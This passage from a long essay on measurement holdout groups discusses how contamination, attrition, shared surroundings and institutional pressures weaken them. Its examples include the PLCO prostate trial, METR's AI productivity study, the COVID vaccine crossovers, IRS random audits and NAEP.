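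Sometimes no correction is needed. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* distinguishes the effect of intending to provide a treatment from the effect of receiving it. A health service deciding whether to send invitations can use the uncorrected difference if people elsewhere would respond the same way.

### The PLCO trial

The American PLCO (prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian) cancer trial shows how much can depend on c. Between 1993 and 2001, ten centres randomly assigned 76,693 men aged 55 to 74 to prostate screening or to their usual care. The centres offered the screening group annual physical examinations for four years and annual PSA tests for six. The PSA test measures a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer. The other men were the holdout, but their own doctors could order the same test, and many did.

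*Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009) reported that 85% of the screening group took the PSA tests. In the usual-care group, the share tested rose from 40% in the first year to 52% in the sixth. The trial's design had assumed 90% and 20%, a gap of 70 percentage points. The actual gap was 45 points in the first year and 33 by the sixth, so the trial would have needed between 2.4 and 4.5 times as many men to keep its intended power.

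After seven years, 50 men in the screening group and 44 in the usual-care group had died of prostate cancer. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 25% reduction in the death rate to a 70% increase. Andriole and colleagues nevertheless concluded that screening had "provided no reduction in death rates at 7 years". They thought contamination was too limited to hide the expected effects of screening, since the screening group had 22% more diagnoses. They thought better treatment, which reached both groups, was potentially a more important reason for the lack of a difference.

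The PLCO trial's figures for the usual-care group left out many tests because its investigators counted a man as tested only if he had had a PSA test in the past year as part of a routine physical examination. In *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial*, Shoag, Mittal and Hu (2016) went back to the trial's questionnaires and included tests at other times and for other reasons. Targeted Oncology's *New analysis of screening data questions current USPSTF PSA recommendations* reports that more than 80% of the usual-care group had had at least one test during the trial. Including the men who were already having repeated tests when they joined raises the share above 90%.

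Neither figure is the right value of c, because one test in six years is not the same as six annual tests, but the choice between them changes the correction greatly. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* gives the rates from the trial's last report, in 2019, as 5.5 deaths per 10,000 person-years in the screening group and 5.9 in the other group. If t is 85% and c is 46%, the midpoint of the original figures, the correction implies that screening prevents about 16% of the deaths that would occur without any testing. If c is 80%, it implies 65%. The uncorrected difference was not statistically significant, so these estimates aren't either.

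In *Reconciling the effects of screening on prostate cancer mortality in the ERSPC and PLCO trials*, Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017) replaced the yes-or-no measure with a measure of intensity. They combined PLCO with ERSPC, a European trial that had found 21% fewer prostate cancer deaths with screening. They estimated the mean lead time in each of the four groups, which is roughly how many years earlier doctors diagnosed cancers than they would have without screening. It was about four years in both screening groups. Among the men not assigned to screening, it was much longer in the American trial than in the European one.

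The risk of dying of prostate cancer fell by 7 to 9% for each year of lead time. At 8% a year, four years of lead time would reduce the risk to 72% of what it would otherwise be (0.92⁴). Using several ways of estimating the lead time, Tsodikov and colleagues estimated that screening reduced the risk in PLCO's screening group by 27 to 32%, compared with no screening.

The PLCO data alone would not show this benefit. In their reanalysis, Tsodikov and colleagues assume that a year of lead time gives the same benefit in both trials. They found no significant difference between the trials, but accept that the analysis may have lacked the power to detect one. They also assume that without screening, diagnoses would have stayed at the American rate of 1986, just before PSA screening began. The estimates are imprecise, and one version has a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 44%.

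Shoag and Hu went further in *Study Used for Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines is Flawed, Physicians Say*, an article from their own institution, Weill Cornell Medicine, and called the trial's results "uninterpretable". That seems too strong. PLCO gave useful evidence that adding an organised programme makes little difference to deaths where most men already have occasional tests. The mistake was to treat the trial as a comparison between screening and no testing. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force relied heavily on the two trials when it recommended against routine PSA screening, and testing then declined. A 30% reduction in deaths would not by itself have settled whether to recommend screening, because screening also finds harmless cancers, and treating them can cause incontinence and impotence.

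About 44% of the men in each group had already had a PSA test before the trial began, which would have removed some detectable cancers from both groups. Records of later tests cannot correct for this earlier contamination.

### Friends, colleagues and doctors

Members of the main group can pass a change on to people in the holdout. For example, a teacher who learns a new method may give her worksheets to a held-out colleague. One warning sign is a shift in the holdout's results soon after the launch, when nothing else has changed. Another is that held-out people know things only the main group was taught, which a short questionnaire can reveal. Comparing held-out people who have many exposed friends with those who have few can also help, but not if the holdout is small. With a 5% holdout, a user with 20 friends has 19 exposed friends on average, and hardly anyone has few. The usual remedy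 is to assign friends or colleagues to the same group.

Doctors can also expose a holdout to a risk score by applying what they learned from it to patients who have no score. Suppose doctors used to give aspirin to 20% of women with a certain combination of risk factors, and now give it to 40% of such women in the holdout. Unless a new guideline explains the increase, the doctors probably learned the pattern from the score. If they later lose the habit, the next score, fitted to these women, will underestimate the risk. A hospital can detect this by recording treatments as well as outcomes, and can limit it by assigning each doctor to either scored patients or the holdout, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest.

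A tool can also make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI and 25.3% of those they did with it.

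A hospital that compared only the later examinations would credit AI with a gain of about 3 percentage points, but detection with AI was still about 3 points lower than in the earlier examinations. This fall may not be due to lost skill, because the study was observational, covered only a few months, and had no centres that went without AI. The number of colonoscopies in the data also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed. To test for lost skill, a hospital would need to measure its doctors' unaided performance before the tool arrives and keep a randomly chosen group of them working without it.

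### People who leave or refuse

If a change improves a service, a larger share of the holdout than of the main group may leave, and those who stay may be the most satisfied. Suppose 10% of the main group and 20% of the holdout don't answer a survey. Among those who do, 50% of the main group and 45% of the holdout are satisfied, so satisfaction appears 5 points higher with the change. If everyone missing from the main group is dissatisfied and everyone missing from the holdout is satisfied, the true figures are 45% and 56%, and satisfaction is 11 points lower with the change. In the opposite case, it is 19 points higher.

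A holdout of the wrong size is the warning sign. A company that puts 5% of 10 million users in a holdout should find about 500,000 there, and chance will rarely change that number by more than 1,400. If it finds only 495,000, something other than chance has removed people. The company can follow up a random sample of the missing people, or use outcomes it can record for everyone, such as payments. If it can do neither, it should report the whole range, here from −11 to +19 points.

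People may also refuse to go without a change being tested, as METR (2026) found when it tried to update a study of AI tools for programmers. In early 2025, it had estimated that the tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. In August 2025, it began a second experiment, which covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it.

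By then, many developers did not want to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks for which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them, so more of these tasks were lost than tasks for which AI was allowed.

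In the raw results, AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first study, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, and describes its data as very weak evidence about how much the speed-up has grown. Suppose 100 tasks would each take the same time without AI, and AI saves 10% of that time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 25%, but if developers withhold those 30 tasks, the experiment will measure only 10%. Dividing by t − c can't correct for this, because the experiment has no times for the withheld tasks.

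The organiser has to record who declines to join and what work people hold back, because these warning signs of refusal appear before the comparison starts. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the experiment would have less statistical power.

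### Surroundings that everyone shares

All these corrections work only if some people have been less exposed than others. A small holdout shares its surroundings with everyone else, so any effect that comes through those surroundings reaches both groups equally. In the dilution formula, t and c are then both 1, so the comparison shows none of the effect and the correction would divide by zero.

Suppose a social media company starts ranking posts by how many reactions they are likely to get, and keeps 1% of users on a chronological feed. Ranking helps readers find posts they like, which raises their satisfaction by 2%. But writers notice that angry posts do well and make theirs angrier, which lowers every reader's satisfaction by 5%. Satisfaction falls by 5% in the holdout and by 3% among everyone else. Comparing the two groups shows a 2% benefit, although readers with the ranked feed are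 3% less satisfied than before, and a larger sample would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

The same problem can hide a benefit. If 95% of a town is vaccinated against measles, the other 5% will rarely meet anyone who has it. A comparison within the town might find few cases in either group and suggest that the vaccine hardly matters. Facebook's ad-free users benefit similarly, since ads shown to others fund their service. Comparing them with users who see ads can show how ads affect a user, but not what Facebook would be like if nobody saw any.

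This limit is especially serious for proxy drift, because people adapt to a measure that governs everyone around them. If the holdout is small, writers have no reason to write for it.

### Holding out whole towns, schools or markets

A company can give the holdout its own surroundings by holding out whole clusters, such as towns. The cost is a loss of power, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If each town has m people and a share ρ of all the variation lies between towns, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

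1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Take the company from the earlier power calculation, with 10 million users and a standard deviation of three times average revenue, and suppose its users live in 1,000 towns of 10,000. If ρ is only 0.001, the factor is about 11. A 5% holdout of individuals could detect a difference of 1.2%, but a 5% holdout of towns, which is 50 towns, could detect only a difference of about 4%. To detect 2%, the company would need to hold out about 26% of towns, but only 1.8% of individuals. Signing up more users in the same towns would hardly help, because most of the remaining error comes from differences between towns. Adjusting for each town's average last year would help more. If that average has a correlation of 0.95 with this year's, the adjustment lowers the detectable difference for 50 towns to about 1.3%.

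Schools contain many of the friendships and shared lessons that spread a teaching method, but pupils at the same school often have similar test scores. If the correlation between schoolmates' scores (ρ) is 0.15 and each school has 100 pupils, the design effect is about 16, so a school provides as much information as about six unrelated pupils. Towns suit services that people use locally, such as taxis. They are less suitable for a social network, because if only 30% of the posts that residents read come from their own town, holding out the town leaves most of what they read unchanged. A whole country or language area would contain more of the posts, but there are few of these to compare. If a company holds out one of 20 countries, and growth normally varies between countries with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it can't distinguish an effect of less than about 6 points from chance.

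People in control clusters can be exposed too. *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention* describes a trial in Madagascar that assigns the catchment areas of whole health facilities, and its planners still expect some women in control areas to use the scheme. They will report the uncorrected difference first, then one corrected using records of who registered. Excluding people who live near a boundary can also reduce this exposure, but it shrinks the sample.

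*Contamination in trials of educational interventions* used simulations to compare cluster designs with individual ones. The two formulas above show when clusters save people. Contamination of an individual design multiplies the sample by 1/(1 − c)², if the whole main group is exposed, so clusters need fewer people only when

c > 1 − 1/√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Assigning individuals, recording who was exposed and correcting the result needs fewer participants than assigning clusters, unless c exceeds about 75% for the schools or about 70% for the towns. Clusters are better justified when the effect comes through shared surroundings, because the result can't then be corrected this way.

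A more elaborate design varies the share of people exposed from place to place. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used it in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study help for young job seekers in France. They randomly chose whether none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible people in each area would be offered help, then assigned individuals within the area. People offered help were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of those who were not. A single holdout in one area would therefore have overstated the programme's benefit, because its members would have missed out on jobs that went to people offered help. Varying the share let the researchers compare people who were not offered help in areas where many others were with people in areas where nobody was. A platform could do the same with towns, but it would need many of them,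 and some would have to go almost entirely without the change.

### Routine checks

- Before starting, record who has already received the change and who declines to take part.
- Measure exposure in both groups at fixed intervals, including how often people were exposed, and count every route by which the change could reach them.
- Compare the size of each group with the number originally assigned to it, and investigate any gap too large for chance.
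- Compare the holdout with its own records from before the change, looking at how people work or treat patients as well as at the outcomes.
- Report the uncorrected difference first, then the corrected one with the values of t and c behind it.
- List the effects that would reach both groups equally, and use whole clusters if those effects could change the decision.

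## Why holdouts are abandoned, and how to end or renew one

Organisations often end holdouts that still work. A holdout costs money every year but repays it only if the proxy drifts, somebody checks the results, and the organisation acts on them. The company in the earlier example has revenue of $100 million a year, and its 5% holdout costs about $200,000 a year, half in forgone revenue and half in an engineer's time. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of drift that would cost $3 million if nobody noticed it. The holdout saves $300,000 a year on average if the company always checks and acts. If the company does so only half the time, the average saving falls to $150,000, which is less than the holdout costs.

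Few managers stay long enough for their own results to approach these averages. There is a 59% chance that five years will pass without any drift, and a manager who leaves after five such years has spent $1 million and seen no benefit. Closing the holdout would have saved money immediately. If drift came later, nobody could easily have traced the loss to her decision, because there would have been no holdout to compare against.

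### Placebo groups in the COVID-19 vaccine trials

Once a trial has shown that a vaccine works, the volunteers who remain on placebo become a holdout group. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes five large COVID-19 vaccine trials that the US government supported, four of which planned to follow volunteers for two years. Moderna's trial began in July 2020, enrolled about 30,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. In the trial, the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. US regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, and Moderna began offering its vaccine to the placebo group.

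WHO (2020) considered completing placebo-controlled vaccine trials important for public health, but accepted that vaccinating millions of other people raised doubts about keeping control groups. Pfizer told a reporter that it had an "ethical duty" to give eligible placebo recipients in its own trial access to its vaccine, according to the Pulitzer Center. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a broad consensus on offering placebo recipients a vaccine.

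*Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* (Baden, El Sahly et al., 2024) reports that 12,649 of Moderna's roughly 15,000 placebo recipients accepted the vaccine. KPBS's *Long-Term Studies Of COVID-19 Vaccines Hurt By Placebo Recipients Getting Immunized* (2021) describes a Kansas site where only a couple of placebo recipients declined. Carlos Fierro, who ran the study there, called vaccinating the placebo group a scientific loss but the right thing to do. Withholding the vaccine might not have saved the comparison, because volunteers could leave the trial and get vaccinated elsewhere, as some did.

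Steven Goodman, a trials specialist at Stanford, told the same reporter that it would become harder to learn how long protection lasted, how well it held against new variants, and whether it differed by age, race or infirmity. The later results show the difficulty. In the winter of 2021–22, participants who had taken a booster dose had 47% fewer cases than those who had not. From April to June 2022, they had about three times the rate of the others, with 31 cases per 1,000 people per month against 10. By then the unboosted group had shrunk to 670 people, and Baden and colleagues suspect that some of them had in effect left the study and stopped reporting illness. The data cannot show whether the booster raised the risk, because nobody had assigned people to these groups at random.

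Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover*, proposed a way to end a placebo group and keep part of the comparison. Placebo recipients get the vaccine, vaccine recipients get a placebo, and nobody learns which they had first. The trial then compares early with late vaccination. Suppose that before the switch there were 125 cases in the placebo group and 25 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented 80% of cases. After the switch, the early group has 41 cases and the late group has 39. If a recent vaccination still prevents 80% of cases, the late group would have had 195 cases without it, so early vaccination still prevents 1 − 41/195, or 79%. If the counts after the switch were 53 and 9 instead, the late group would have had 45 cases without the vaccine. The early group, with 53, would be doing worse than unvaccinated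 people.

This calculation can detect waning protection but not the effect of a new variant. If a variant cut protection from 80% to 40% in both groups, the groups would still have equal case counts and the formula would still give 80%. The design is also much weaker than a lasting placebo group at detecting late harm. Follmann and colleagues calculated that it would probably miss a doubling of risk in a small subgroup but had a reasonable chance of detecting a quadrupling.

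Of the five trials, only Novavax's used a blinded crossover, starting in April 2021. In the others, people who learned that they had been on the vaccine all along might have taken more risks than those who had just received it. Blinding can also fail, as when one Moderna volunteer correctly guessed from her strong reaction to the second dose that she had received the vaccine. *Estimating vaccine efficacy during open-label follow-up of COVID-19 vaccine trials* replaces the missing placebo group with infection data from the wider population, but volunteers may differ from that population in ways that no adjustment captures.

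A lost comparison is also hard to rebuild. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would require placebo-controlled data on COVID-19 vaccines for people aged 50 to 64. Pfizer and BioNTech set out to recruit at least 25,000 healthy adults, but closed enrolment in March 2026 because too few had joined, according to Reuters' *Pfizer, BioNTech halt US trial of COVID-19 vaccine over low enrollment* (2026). BioSpace's *Pfizer, BioNTech Halt Large US COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Over Slow Enrollment* quotes an executive involved in the trial as saying that more than 80% of willing patients failed the health screening. Even a successful trial could not have answered the questions that were open in 2021, because it would have tested an updated vaccine on a population that already had considerable immunity.

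### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a formula to select tax returns that probably contain errors. Audits of those returns reveal little about the ones it doesn't select. If people find a new way to underpay, the formula may miss it, and the audit records won't show the failure. For about 30 years, the IRS guarded against this with the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which audited every line of a random sample of returns. The sample was a holdout because the formula wasn't used to choose it.

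The General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal agencies for Congress, reported that IRS officials thought the programme too expensive, too intrusive for honest taxpayers and too slow to produce useful data (GAO, 1993). The IRS had proposed a much smaller version in 1991, but GAO's *Tax Compliance* (1995) found that these criticisms did not justify the change. The IRS then planned its most comprehensive round yet, which would start in November 1995 and cover about 153,000 individuals and businesses.

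On 23 October 1995 the IRS postponed that round indefinitely. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996) gives budget concerns as the reason, and also describes considerable pressure from Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers. GAO had known of no other data that would let the IRS target its audits as effectively. The last detailed study dated from the late 1980s and the next one covered returns for 2001, so in the meantime the IRS had to rely on old evidence about how people cheated. An outdated formula sends auditors to more people who have done nothing wrong. The postponement spared some honest taxpayers a random audit, but it may also have led to more pointless targeted audits of others.

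The revived version, the National Research Program, was designed to be less of a burden. GAO's *Tax Administration* report of June 2002 describes a plan to review 49,000 of more than 129 million individual returns, or about one in 2,600. IRS staff would first check each return against IRS and third-party records, and would not contact every taxpayer. GAO judged the design sound, but a check against existing records can miss cash income that nobody recorded. The change of method also makes it harder to tell whether compliance changed between the 1980s and 2001. Using both methods on the same returns for one year would have helped, but the old programme had already stopped.

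### Research flocks and national tests

A holdout can end for lack of money or staff even when nobody objects to it. Fulton and Delany (2003), in *Poultry Genetic Resources*, warned that North American universities were disposing of research flocks as budgets shrank and the scientists who kept them retired. A control line needs feed, housing and daily care, and often depends on one professor. When that person retires, the department can save money by closing a flock whose value few of the remaining staff understand.

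These losses came just before the flocks would have become more useful. Scientists published a draft of the chicken genome in 2004, which made it much easier to find the genes that selection had changed. Wooden breast was first described in 2014. A university that closed a control line in 2000 could not have considered the line's value for studying either, and nobody can recreate an unselected 1950s chicken by breeding modern ones.

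NAEP, the main check on American state tests, lost staff and planned tests in 2025. In February, the Department of Education cancelled a test of 17-year-olds. The test was part of a series that began in the early 1970s, but that age group had last taken it in 2012. In March, layoffs reduced the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, from about 100 employees to three. In April, NAEP's governing board dropped about a dozen tests planned through 2032, including fourth-grade science and writing.

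The board kept the fourth- and eighth-grade reading and mathematics tests, which federal law requires every two years. On that schedule, states still have their main audit measure in late 2026, but they have lost checks on other subjects and ages. Further cuts could make the remaining tests less precise without ending them. If officials halved the number of schools tested, the typical error in a state's two-year change would rise from 0.047 to about 0.066 standard deviations, more than the average gap between state tests and NAEP.

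### Holdouts without a question

At LinkedIn, often nobody knew what a holdout was for. The company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and teams increasingly kept a few users on the old version after a launch. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that most of these holdouts ran for a long time and eventually ended "without any learning". The paper gives no count, so this is one company's impression, but it is plausible, because a team that hasn't decided what result would change its mind has little reason to look at the results.

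Xu and colleagues recommend a long holdout only when the team has a clear objective. The team might expect the effect to change as people get used to a feature, think users will take time to discover it, or want to know whether a large early gain will last before putting it in a financial forecast.

They also warn that a small test isn't necessarily cheap. Suppose a change reduces revenue by 1%. Showing it to 10% of users for two weeks costs as much as showing it to everyone for 1.4 days, and the test still won't detect the loss. Showing it to half the users for two days costs as much as showing it to everyone for one day, and does detect the loss. But a two-day test cannot replace a holdout when the harm takes months to appear.

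Their advice could also rule out holdouts meant to catch drift that nobody suspects. A team can still justify one by asking a general question with a definite outcome, such as whether subscribers who received last year's changes are more likely to renew than those who did not. The team also needs to decide when it will check the result and what it would do if the result were bad.

### The ethics of withholding

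Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to have a holdout, since without one the whole population is exposed to the score's errors. Withholding the pre-eclampsia score causes roughly one extra case for every 310 women held out, but the records from those women improve care for a much larger number. They accept that the argument fails where nobody may go without a score. They find holdouts easier to defend for tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections, where the outcome isn't life-threatening and cases are usually found through ordinary care.

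Comparing total harms and benefits doesn't answer the objection that a holdout is unfair, because the women who bear the burden are not the ones who benefit. A woman in the holdout will usually have given birth before the next score is ready. Random selection at least gives every woman the same chance of being held out, and it prevents a health service from placing the burden on its poorest district. But it doesn't justify a burden that is otherwise unacceptable.

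Consent is another difficulty. Patients usually volunteer for an ordinary trial when doctors don't know which treatment is better, but a holdout for a proven score withholds something doctors believe helps. If patients can refuse after learning they are in the holdout, those at highest risk may be the most likely to leave, and the next score would then be fitted to data that underrepresents them. A hospital can instead ask patients before it assigns them and randomise only those who agree. The comparison is then fair, although it may not apply to people who refused.

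Consent doesn't always justify keeping a control group untreated. Volunteers in the COVID-19 vaccine trials had agreed that they might get a placebo, and KPBS notes that nobody had promised them special treatment. But they agreed before any vaccine was authorised, so their consent is weak grounds for keeping them unvaccinated afterwards.

The Tuskegee study shows what can happen without these protections. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama without treating the disease. Its doctors deceived the men about their condition and told them they were being treated. By the late 1940s penicillin was the standard cure, but the researchers withheld it and helped prevent the men from getting it elsewhere. The study ended only after a newspaper report caused a public outcry.

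The pre-eclampsia holdout is very different, because it would not leave women untreated. But this defence weakens as the score becomes established. After ten years, using the score may be part of ordinary care, and doctors may have become worse at judging risk without it. A health service therefore has to justify the holdout again at each refit, using current estimates of the harm.

Facebook's minimal integrity holdout gave a random group of users weaker protection from low-quality content. The company had a good case for running it, because the early results proved misleading. Clickbait mostly wastes people's time, so the burden on each user was probably small. But the users had agreed at most to general terms of service, and the company stood to profit from what it learned. Low-quality posts they shared could also reach friends outside the group.

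Such a test seems defensible for clickbait if it includes only adults and has an end date, and if the company tells users about its long tests and lets them opt out. The same argument would not justify weakening a filter against posts that encourage self-harm, because better measurement cannot make up for someone's serious injury. Facebook could instead strengthen that filter for a random group, so that nobody gets less protection than they have now. This would show whether more protection helps, but not how much the existing filter helps.

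### Setting an end date and rotating the group

The owner of a holdout should fix the outcomes and measurement dates in advance, and should also write down the question the holdout is meant to answer, the smallest difference that would matter, who will act on the result, and an end date. Anyone who wants to continue the holdout beyond that date should have to state a new question.

An automatic end date suits a software holdout, because the company can start another next month. A control line or an old forest can't be replaced, so its owners should set a date for review instead, and should offer the holdout to another institution before closing it.

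A company can also replace one permanent group with a series of short ones. For example, it could start a new group of 2.5% of users every six months and end each group after a year, so that 5% of users are in a holdout at any time. Over ten years, half of all users would each go without new changes for one year, whereas with a permanent group the same 5% would go without them for all ten years. Because the short groups overlap, the company always has one that is at least six months old.

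Short groups, however, are poor at detecting slow drift. Suppose the changes reduce revenue by 0.3% a year, or 3% over ten years. With 10 million users and the same variation in spending as before, the smallest difference each short group can detect is about 1.7%, so none is likely to reveal the decline. The company can add the yearly results together, but their errors accumulate too. Even with all 20 groups, the smallest ten-year difference it could detect is about 3.8%, compared with 1.2% for a permanent 5% group.

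A permanent group of only 0.5% would match the 3.8%. A company worried about slow drift could therefore keep a permanent group of that size alongside the short ones, if it can maintain the old version. The permanent group would also reveal effects that take more than a year to appear, which the short groups can't show, however many there are.

### Stopping early and choosing an owner

The owner of a holdout needs to decide in advance what would end it early. If people in the holdout are suffering because they lack a beneficial change, they should receive it. If the change is harming the people who received it, which is the kind of problem a holdout is meant to detect, the company should withdraw it. The rules should also cover outside events, such as a new treatment that makes the old care unacceptable.

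Checking a holdout repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the owner tests for a difference four times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%. Testing at the 1.25% level each time keeps that chance below 5%. When the possible harm is serious, the owner might reasonably accept more false alarms, because stopping a holdout by mistake usually does less harm than leaving people in danger.

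A company ending a software holdout can learn more by moving a random half of the group to the new version first. For the next few months, it can compare that half with the half still waiting, and with long-standing users of the new version to see whether the holdout left any lasting effect. This approach follows the early and late treatment used in the vaccine trials, and it delays the change for only part of the group.

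Someone other than the team whose work is being checked should control the holdout, because that team has the most to gain from closing it or choosing a convenient outcome. The five US vaccine trials shared a single safety board of 11 members, which could see results by treatment group while the trials were running. Mena Lora and colleagues say that sharing a board let lessons from one trial inform the others. A company could give control of its holdout to its finance or audit department.

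Independence alone does little to protect a holdout. An owner outside the team also needs a separate budget, or a rule that others cannot easily change. GAO defended the random tax audits for years but could only make recommendations. NAEP has its own governing board but still depended on the Education Department for staff and contracts. The reading and mathematics tests that survived were the ones that federal law required.

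### Frozen embryos, stored seeds and archived software

Storing a holdout is often cheaper than keeping it alive. Breeders can freeze cattle embryos, which need liquid nitrogen but no feed, and implant them decades later. Freezing also stops genetic drift and unintended selection. But it rules out yearly comparisons, so nobody will notice harm until someone thaws the embryos and raises the animals. A single tank can fail, so it is safer to divide the collection between two sites.

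Stored semen is even cheaper. Schwab, Baas and colleagues (2006) used semen from Duroc boars of the 1980s to study the effects of selecting pigs for leanness. The offspring of more recent boars were leaner, but their meat had less fat within the muscle and was less tender. Because a father supplies only half the genes, such a comparison shows about half the difference between the old and new animals. To recover an old line from semen alone, breeders have to inseminate each new generation of females with it. After five generations, about 97% of the genes come from the old line.

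Birds are harder to store. Their eggs contain too much yolk to freeze, and semen cannot restore the chromosome that hens pass only to their daughters. Scientists can freeze the cells that develop into eggs and sperm and later put them into the embryos of other chickens, but this takes more skill and equipment. A university that plans to close a flock has to collect and freeze these cells while the birds are still alive.

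Seed banks let scientists grow old and new plants side by side. But seeds slowly die in storage, and the survivors may not represent the original population. Growing fresh seed every few decades solves that problem but allows drift and selection to resume. A seed bank also doesn't preserve the soil, fungi and old trees of a reserved plot. Chemists can still analyse Rothamsted's soil and crop samples, which go back to the 1840s, but those samples cannot show how an unfertilised field would respond to this year's weather.

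A software company can archive an old version of its product, along with the data and models it needs, and later give it to a random group of users for a few weeks. This avoids maintaining a live holdout for years, but old code may stop working with new databases or contain security faults, so engineers should check it regularly. Because those users will have spent years with the newer product, their behaviour will show how people react to switching back, which may be quite different from how they would have behaved without ever switching.
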